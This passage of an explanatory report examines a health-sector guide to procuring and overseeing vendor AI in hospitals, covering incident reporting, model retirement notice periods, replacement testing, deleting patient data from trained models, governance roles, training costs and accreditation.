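Neither Part 803 nor the breach rule would require the hospital to report the allergy incident, even if a patient had died, because the note-drafter isn't a medical device and nobody saw PHI without permission. Some states, though, require hospitals to report serious medical errors whatever caused them. The hospital could also tell a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that collects such reports in confidence, so that other customers of the vendor might learn of the problem.

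These rules require a report of biased output or corrupted data only if it leads to one of the events above. If the sepsis alert counts as a medical device and a faulty data feed contributes to a death, the hospital must report the death.

### Two documented failures

In May 2025 Serviceaide, which sells AI tools for IT support desks, told the health department about a breach that affected 483,126 people. It had left a database of patient information from Catholic Health, a hospital system in western New York, open to the internet for nearly seven weeks in autumn 2024. The exposed information included Social Security numbers, prescriptions and clinical details. Serviceaide found no evidence that anyone had copied the information but couldn't rule that out.

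The company discovered the problem on 15 November 2024, almost six months before it reported the breach. The cause was an unprotected database, not an AI model, so the guide's ordinary security questions were at least as relevant as the ones about AI.

The other case, which did not arise in healthcare, is closer to the allergy example. In August and September 2025, three technical faults at Anthropic made some answers from its Claude models worse. According to the company's published account, one fault sent requests to wrongly configured servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first. After a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Anthropic's tests had not caught the decline that users were reporting. The model's name and version stayed the same throughout, so a vendor's AI bill of materials would not have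 shown any change.

### How much notice a vendor can give

Phase 6 covers the end of a product's life. The guide says vendors should give at least 12 to 18 months' notice, state the last dates for support and security patches, recommend a replacement, and help move data. It acknowledges that a vendor may not control the models it relies on, but doesn't compare this notice period with the notice that model providers give.

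Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. On 23 November 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. OpenAI's minimum notice varies by type of model, and it can shorten the notice for safety or compliance reasons. The table shows how much of the guide's period the vendor would still have to cover.

| Model | Provider's minimum notice | Gap to 12 months | Gap to 18 months |
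|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | About 10 months | About 16 months |
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | 3 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| OpenAI, previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks | About 11½ months | About 17½ months |

Minimum notice periods are not always reliable. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice rather than six, and the company's list of retirements doesn't give a reason. In the title of a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

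According to Google Cloud's *model versions*, Google announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out and blocks new access one month before that date. A vendor therefore couldn't adopt the old model as an emergency fallback during that month.

Some vendors can plan further ahead. Anthropic publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, will remain available until at least 9 November 2027, so a vendor that adopted it at release could count on 12 months, and one that adopts it later can count on less. The earliest date for Claude Haiku 4.5 passed in October 2026, so Anthropic could now retire it with 60 days' notice.

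A note-drafter may also depend on several models with different retirement dates. If it used GPT-4o to write notes and OpenAI's whisper-1 to transcribe speech, its vendor would have to replace GPT-4o by 14 January 2027 and whisper-1 by 26 February, and the hospital would have two changes to test.

A vendor can't promise 12 months' notice of a model's retirement if the model's provider promises only two months' notice, but it can promise 12 months' notice before ending its own product, because it can move the product to a newer model. The contract should therefore require a long notice period for ending the product and a shorter one for changing the model. The hospital can also check the providers' public retirement lists every month, using the model names in the AI bill of materials. It should ask which cloud service the vendor uses, because Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates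 for some of Anthropic's models.

### Replacing the product or doing without it

When a product is about to be retired, the guide tells the organisation to reconsider whether it needs AI for the task. If the note-drafter saves doctors at the hypothetical hospital only a few minutes a day, they could type their own notes while the hospital chooses a replacement carefully. The guide also suggests an "expedited" vendor evaluation, but a hospital that can manage without the tool for three months doesn't need to hurry.

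The hospital then lists the data the vendor holds. Signed notes are already in the patient record, but the vendor may also have recordings, transcripts, first drafts, doctors' corrections and logs. Some of this may be evidence in a lawsuit, so the hospital's lawyers should decide what to keep before anyone deletes anything.

Sample clause 8 requires the vendor to return the data within 30 days in a format that other systems can read, destroy its own copies and provide up to 40 hours of help. The sample text doesn't require the vendor to wait for the hospital to check the export before destroying those copies, so if the files turned out to be incomplete, the originals might already be gone. The hospital should add that the vendor may destroy data only after the hospital confirms in writing that the export works. It could also export important data every few months, since a bankrupt vendor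 may have no staff left to help.

Once the hospital has its data, it closes the product's user accounts, cancels its access keys and removes its connections to the record system. Otherwise, an attacker could get in through an old connection that nobody monitors.

### Testing whether a replacement is equivalent

The guide calls for the hospital to compare the old and new systems' outputs and confirm that the replacement performs at least as well. The hospital must collect the old system's results while that system still runs. For the note-drafter, it can reuse the practice drafts from its update checks. OpenAI similarly advises developers to run representative requests through both models before switching.

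Equal averages are weak evidence of equivalence. Suppose the old sepsis alert caught 40 of 50 past cases and the new one catches 42. The new alert finds eight cases that the old one missed, but it also misses six that the old one caught. The difference is 2 in 50, or 4 percentage points in favour of the new alert. For paired results like these, the approximate 95% range is:

(8 − 6)/50 ± 1.96 × √(8 + 6 − (8 − 6)²/50)/50 ≈ 4% ± 15%

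The new alert could therefore be anywhere from 11 points worse to 19 points better. The hospital should decide beforehand how much worse would be acceptable. With a limit of five points, it would need about 690 sepsis cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the new alert was within the limit, assuming the two alerts were equally good and disagreed this often. The invented hospital would take about three and a half years to see that many cases, so it would have to pool results with other hospitals or accept weaker evidence.

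Nurses should also look at the six cases that only the old alert caught. If all six patients had cancer, the hospital would know where the new alert needs extra checks.

### Patient data inside a model

Sample BAA provision 8 requires the vendor to return or destroy all PHI when the agreement ends, including PHI "embedded in AI model weights". The part about weights matters only if the vendor trained or adapted a model with the hospital's data, because drafting a note doesn't normally change a model's weights. The transcript may still remain in logs and caches.

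If the vendor did train a model on PHI, deleting the records afterwards doesn't change the model. Similarly, if four patients are aged 40, 50, 60 and 90, their average age is 60, and deleting the list of ages doesn't change that figure. Anyone who knows the average and three of the ages can still work out the fourth.

It's easy to remove one patient from an average: (4 × 60 − 90) ÷ 3 = 50. A neural network is much harder to correct, because it learns in steps. In the simplest form of training, each step is:

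*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η*∇*L*(*w*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

Here *w* stands for the weights, *x* for a training example, *L* for the model's error on that example and *η* for the size of the step. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the step goes the opposite way. Each step starts from weights shaped by all the earlier examples, so one patient's record affects every later step, and nobody can simply subtract its contribution at the end.

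Some models also memorise parts of their training text. In a 2021 study, Carlini and colleagues got the language model GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages word for word, some of which contained people's names and contact details.

The most reliable remedy is to delete the model and train a new one without the hospital's records. That may be practical for a small sepsis model but very expensive for a large language model. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 that requires less retraining. The developer splits the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To remove one patient's record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. The developer must set this up before training starts, and if a hospital's records are spread across all 20 parts, removing them still means retraining every model.

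Other methods of "machine unlearning" adjust the finished model so it no longer reproduces certain information. Testers then try to extract the information, or to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. If they fail, the vendor has some evidence that the method worked, but another attack might succeed. In a paper presented in 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods and found that the models still retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. After they compressed the models by storing the weights less precisely, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%.

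The guide requires the vendor to certify destruction under NIST 800-88, a federal standard for erasing data, but links to Revision 1, from 2014. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Revision 2 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced that version in September 2025, seven months before the guide came out. Revision 2 replaces most of the detailed erasure techniques with references to other standards and helps organisations decide how far to trust a vendor's erasure methods.

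Both revisions cover storage media, such as disks. NIST defines sanitisation as making access to the data on the media infeasible for a given level of effort. The standard covers erasing every disk that holds a model, because the model is stored as a file, but it offers no method for removing the influence of one hospital's data from a model that the vendor continues to use. A vendor could wipe the hospital's transcripts, keep the model it trained on them, and accurately certify that it had sanitised its disks under the standard.

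A vendor could delete a model version adapted only for one hospital without affecting anyone else. It is far less likely to delete a model that it trained on data from 50 hospitals and still sells to the other 49. But regulators have forced such deletions. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete face-recognition models that it had developed with users' photos.

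HIPAA is more lenient than the guide. It requires a vendor to return or destroy PHI at the end of a BAA "if feasible". If that isn't feasible, the vendor must continue to protect the PHI and may use it only for the purposes that make its return or destruction infeasible. A vendor might argue that this exception covers its shared model, so the hospital should settle in the contract whether it does. The destruction certificate should cite Revision 2 for disks and backups. In a separate statement, the vendor should list any models it trained on the hospital's data and specify whether it deleted each one, retrained it without the data or used an unlearning method.

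## Who does the work, what it costs and who has taken it up

Each phase of the guide creates work for people who already have other jobs. Suppose a hospital has one manager for both IT and security, a privacy officer who also handles compliance, a purchasing manager and a part-time lawyer. Those four would have to share most of the tasks with the hospital's doctors and nurses.

### The governing body

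The sample policy in Appendix B requires a governing body for AI but leaves its membership, risk categories and approval criteria to each organisation, which suits hospitals of different sizes. Embedded AI must stay switched off until the governing body has reviewed it. The policy also forbids any purchase until the information security, IT and compliance departments have all approved it, and AI for patient care needs further approval from the leaders of the departments concerned. The policy doesn't make clear who has the final decision if the governing body wants a product and one department refuses.

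The governance guide that the Health Sector Coordinating Council published in June is more specific. It advises hospitals with fewer than 200 beds to give the job to an existing committee, such as the one for quality and patient safety, and to make one leader a part-time AI liaison. It recommends a standing subcommittee for hospitals with 200 to 500 beds and a dedicated committee for larger ones.

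If doctors want a tool with an unresolved security problem that could harm patients, the governance guide requires the committee to reject it, whatever its clinical benefit. For other security problems, the committee can accept the risk in writing, with extra safeguards and a deadline for a fix. The heads of security, medicine and privacy can each take a dispute to senior executives.

Two of the guide's other provisions fit small hospitals badly. The guide suggests that a small hospital may need a formal committee once it has five active AI systems, or one rated High or Critical. The sepsis alert is rated High, so the invented hospital would need a committee immediately. The hospital can set a different threshold, though, and probably should, since the same six people would sit on the new committee and have more meetings without any added expertise.

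The other is a maturity model that scores an organisation's governance from 1 to 5. An organisation needs to reach level 4 before it deploys a High-risk system. Level 4 involves periodic audits and a quarterly update of the list that matches the hospital's controls to regulations, which a part-time liaison is unlikely to manage. Applied literally, the rule would keep many small hospitals from using a sepsis alert, so the invented hospital should treat level 4 as a long-term target.

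### Who answers for each task

The matrix in Appendix D of the April guide covers 36 activities. For each one, it lists who does the work ("responsible"), who must answer for the result ("accountable"), who gives advice ("consulted") and who hears about it ("informed").

The matrix is most useful for tasks that nobody would otherwise own. For example, IT staff can see that a sepsis alert is running but not that it misses cases, and nurses may assume IT checks its accuracy. The matrix makes the business owner (usually a department head) accountable for monitoring drift and bias.

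Such a matrix normally has one accountable person for each task, so that nobody can assume a colleague has dealt with it. The guide's matrix has two or three accountable parties for 14 of the 36 activities, and lists "CIO/CISO" (the head of IT or the head of security) for another. The last column of this table shows how a hospital could divide some of these duties.

| Activity | Accountable in the guide | A clearer division |
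|---|---|---|
| Testing an update | Head of IT, business owner | Head of IT for connections, business owner for accuracy |
| Checking settings after an update | Heads of security and IT | Head of IT, with security staff checking a sample |
| Returning to an earlier version | Head of IT, business owner | Business owner for the decision, head of IT for carrying it out |
| Notifying regulators | General counsel, chief compliance officer | Compliance officer, after legal advice |
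| Threat modelling | Vendor, business owners, IT security | Head of security, using the vendor's draft |

The guide assigns threat modelling to the vendor. This entry is the most confused because it lists IT security as both accountable and consulted. A hospital should instead use the matrix in the governance guide, which assigns the work to the hospital's security team and data scientists and makes the head of security accountable.

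In the April matrix, clinical leaders also give only advice and are not responsible or accountable for any task, unless one of them is the business owner. The governance guide, by contrast, says clinical representatives should have "appropriate authority (not merely advisory input)" over decisions that affect care. In its matrix, the head of security is accountable for detecting security incidents, and the chief medical officer is accountable for detecting clinical incidents and for working out which patients an incident affected. The April matrix has no separate row for identifying affected patients.

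At the invented hospital, the manager who runs both IT and security would be accountable, alone or jointly, for at least 23 of the 36 activities. Combining the jobs removes some of the shared duties but also removes a check, because the person who installs an update would also approve its security settings. The privacy officer could review the settings of products that handle PHI.

### The training load

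The training curriculum has twelve modules that total 975 minutes, or 16 hours 15 minutes. Everyone takes the first three, and the rest depend on a person's role. Here is the load for a plausible team of eleven at the invented hospital:

| Role | Modules | Time per person | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 1–4, 11 | 5 h 15 min | 2 | 10 h 30 min |
| Purchasing, legal and privacy | 1–3, 5–7 | 7 h 45 min | 3 | 23 h 15 min |
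| IT and security | 1–3, 8–10 | 8 h 15 min | 2 | 16 h 30 min |
| Clinical leaders and business owners | 1–4, 8, 12 | 7 h 45 min | 4 | 31 h |
| **Total** | | | **11** | **81 h 15 min** |

At an assumed average of $75 an hour, the team's time would cost about $6,100. If all eleven took every module, they would spend almost 179 hours between them. Neither figure includes the instructors' time, two to four weeks of preparation, or the yearly refresher.

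The guide is inconsistent about who takes which module. Its checklist assigns several roles more modules than its role paths do. Following the checklist, including the final module it recommends to everyone, would take a business owner 10 hours 15 minutes instead of 7 hours 45 minutes, and a security analyst 11 hours 45 minutes instead of 8 hours 15 minutes. The role paths don't mention privacy or compliance staff, so the table puts the privacy officer with the lawyers.

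The checklist also requires trainees to complete a risk-rating exercise with "100% accuracy". The exercise would be hard to mark fairly because the guide's methods can give the same product different ratings, as they did for the sepsis alert. An instructor would need an answer key that explains each rating.

The clinical path is for people who choose and oversee AI. If all 30 doctors who use the note-drafter took it, they would spend more than 232 hours in total on topics such as business cases and go-live approval. They would probably benefit more from an hour with the tool, looking for errors in practice drafts.

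### A minimum programme for 100 beds

The April guide promises small and rural organisations "baseline requirements and minimum question-sets", but it does not list the requirements in one place. The six controls that apply to AI products of every tier come closest to a baseline. The governance guide includes a tiered vendor questionnaire about a page long, which may be a more practical starting point than the April guide's 101 questions.

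Many hospitals may also lack the ordinary vendor-risk process that the guide builds on. The health department's 2023 *Hospital Cyber Resiliency Initiative Landscape Analysis* reported that only 49% of hospitals considered their coverage of supply-chain risk adequate. The figure is self-reported and predates the guide, but it suggests that hospitals adopting the guide will often have to do work they should have done already.

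The following programme is one possible minimum for the invented hospital. It covers the note-drafter and the sepsis alert, and the hospital would only list and rate its low-risk products. The hours are rough estimates for the first year.

| Task | What the hospital does | Hours | What it drops | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Six members of the quality committee discuss AI for half an hour a month | 36 | A separate AI committee | Urgent decisions wait or fall to one person |
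| Inventory | Interviews department heads and writes to vendors | 24 | Network and process monitoring | Staff use public chatbots unnoticed |
| Vendor review | Asks the note-drafting vendor twelve questions and gets a full questionnaire for the sepsis alert | 40 | Full questionnaires for Medium products | A vendor's false answer goes undetected |
| Contracts | Negotiates a few essential terms and the BAA | 30 | Site inspections and a veto over updates | The vendor changes the model before the hospital can test it |
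| Testing | Checks 100 drafts and tries spoken commands; reviews sepsis cases with other hospitals | 80 | A duplicate system and its own penetration test | Rare errors and differences between patient groups |
| Monitoring | Runs practice recordings, checks settings and reviews missed sepsis cases | 100 | Dashboards and monthly statistics | A slow decline stays hidden for a year or more |
| Failures | Writes a shutdown plan and practises it once | 18 | Its own technical investigation | The vendor controls most of the evidence |
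| Training | The liaison takes all twelve modules and five colleagues take the first three | 32.5 | Role paths and certificates | Most of the knowledge leaves with the liaison |

The total is about 360 hours, or 17% of a full-time job. At $75 an hour, that would cost $27,000, compared with $60,000 a year for the note-drafter in the earlier example. If the tool saved the hospital's doctors a combined eight hours a day, it would take 45 working days to save as many hours as the programme requires.

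The programme keeps the controls the guide requires for the High-rated sepsis alert, but the bias assessment will be weak unless enough hospitals pool their cases. The hospital could cut the hours further by using fewer AI products, which is a legitimate result of Phase 0.

The most serious weakness of this plan is that it depends on the liaison. A second person should at least know how to switch off each product and whom to call at each vendor.

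### Endorsements and use

The American Hospital Association publicised the guide on the day of its release, in a notice that includes praise for its "practical, step-by-step guidance" (AHA, 2026). In its notice about the governance guide, the association calls that document a "must-read" for healthcare organisations and their vendors (AHA, 2026).

Federal support for the guides is not fully independent. ONC, the federal health IT office, announced the governance guide's release and is a member of the group behind it, according to the American Society of Retina Specialists' notice *ONC Announces New AI-Cybersecurity Governance Framework for Healthcare*. ASPR, which recommended both guides in October, works with the council on protecting the health sector.

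Ed Gaudet of Censinet co-led the work on both guides, and the company promotes the April one as a way to review third-party AI "from start to finish". Censinet argues that the guide is influential enough to shape vendor reviews because of its length, its link to NIST's framework and the council's 480 members. But members haven't necessarily read it, and these endorsements don't show how many hospitals use the guide or how much of it they follow.

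Before the guide was published, Arnett, the chief editor of the trade magazine *24×7*, welcomed the preview as a shared starting point but questioned how consistently organisations would apply the guidance, "especially in smaller or resource-constrained settings". The final guide only partly addresses this concern, because it leaves small hospitals to work out the minimum for themselves.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council calls the April guide a "living document" and asks readers for feedback, so a later edition could correct its mistakes. The governance guide already improves on parts of the April guide, such as the scoring scale, but adds new problems. It wrongly cites section 524B, the device-security law, as the source of the HIPAA rules. It also gives vendors up to 72 hours to report a security breach, unless the BAA or the law sets a shorter limit, while the April guide suggests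 24 to 48 hours. A hospital that copies from both should use the shorter deadline.

### Whether such programmes reduce harm

The April guide has no data on whether its practices prevent breaches or injuries. Some of its steps have support, since local tests of the Epic sepsis model found weaknesses that the vendor's figures did not show. But finding a weakness protects patients only if the hospital acts on it.

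Evidence from comparable programmes is only suggestive. HITRUST, a company that certifies the security of healthcare vendors and others, reported in 2025 that 0.59% of its certified environments had a breach in the previous year. HITRUST sells the certification, and companies that seek it may already have had better security. The figure also isn't compared with one for similar uncertified companies, so it can't show how many breaches the certification prevented.

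In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (*MIS Quarterly*, 2014), Kwon and Johnson found that healthcare organisations that invested in security before a failure had fewer later failures than those that invested in response to one. The link was weaker when outside pressure had prompted the investment. The study was observational and predates today's AI products, but it gives some reason to expect that a hospital will benefit less from the guide's forms if it completes them only to satisfy an auditor than if it uses them to make decisions.

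Researchers could run a better test without waiting for rare disasters. They could ask hospitals to find every product that relies on a particular language-model company, then compare the times of those that use the guide with those that don't. The comparison would show whether the inventories and supplier lists work, but faster answers wouldn't prove that patients were safer.

### The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI

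The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, has developed a separate set of AI standards with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians. When the partners announced their collaboration in June 2025, they planned to produce playbooks, tools and a certification programme, and expected to reach more than 80% of US healthcare organisations (Joint Commission, 2025).

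The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI released their first AI guidance on 17 September 2025. It includes recommendations on AI policies, local validation and monitoring, according to AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance in partnership with Coalition for Health AI* (2025). Yoo, Ratican and colleagues explain in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is non-binding and also covers privacy, data security, bias and the reporting of safety events. Much of this overlaps with the April guide.

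The Joint Commission's voluntary certification followed in June 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). It assesses a hospital's governance, data management, monitoring, training, and work to reduce risk and bias. It does not certify AI products, so a certified hospital could still buy a sepsis alert that performs poorly.

CHAI released its playbooks the week before. They have eight parts, including one on managing third parties, and more than 100 healthcare organisations helped develop them, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman describes them as a practical framework for organisations that want the certification.

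| Document | Main subject | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| HSCC's April guide | Buying and overseeing vendors' AI | None |
| HSCC's governance guide | Cybersecurity of all AI, including a hospital's own | None |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance, 2025 | Responsible use of AI in general | None |
| CHAI playbooks, 2026 | Putting that guidance into practice | None |
| Joint Commission certification, 2026 | The hospital's governance and safeguards | Joint Commission |

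The April guide offers more detail on vendors, including contract clauses and questions that a hospital can copy, but the certification has somebody outside the hospital check the work. A hospital could use both, for example by presenting the inventory, risk ratings and test results it produces by following the April guide as evidence for the certification.

A small hospital may struggle to keep up with so much advice. In *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, Hughes (2026) reports that nearly 100 health system, insurer and industry leaders are preparing another set of playbooks and a tool for assessing AI cyber risk, due by the end of 2026. The invented hospital should keep one inventory and one set of records and match them to each new document, instead of starting a new programme every time.

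### How advice could become an expectation

Hospitals are most likely to face AI requirements through accreditation. Medicare accepts Joint Commission accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets most of its conditions for taking part in the programme, so a new accreditation standard has far more force than a voluntary certificate. The Health Sector Coordinating Council tells hospitals to expect and prepare for AI-specific accreditation requirements. If they come, the Joint Commission will probably base them on its own work with CHAI. Following the April guide would then be one way to meet the vendor requirements, but it would not be mandatory.

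Arnett identifies Michael DeGraff, the Joint Commission's chief information security officer, as a member of the council's cybersecurity group. His membership may help keep the two organizations' advice consistent, but it doesn't commit the Joint Commission to adopting the guide.

Insurers could act sooner because they can change their application forms every year. The governance guide tells hospitals to find out whether their cyber and malpractice policies exclude AI-related claims, and whether they must disclose the AI they use. If an insurer began asking for an AI inventory, a hospital without one might pay more or get less cover.

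Giving an insurer a careless answer could be worse than giving none. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the manufacturer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides then agreed to cancel the policy. A hospital could face a similar dispute if it told its insurer that it followed the April guide but had only downloaded it.

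Large buyers can also make the guide's advice binding by putting its clauses into their contracts. If a 40-hospital system required the note-drafting vendor to give notice of every model change, the vendor might find it easier to notify all its customers. The invented hospital would then benefit without negotiating, but it would have a right to the notice only if its own contract included one.
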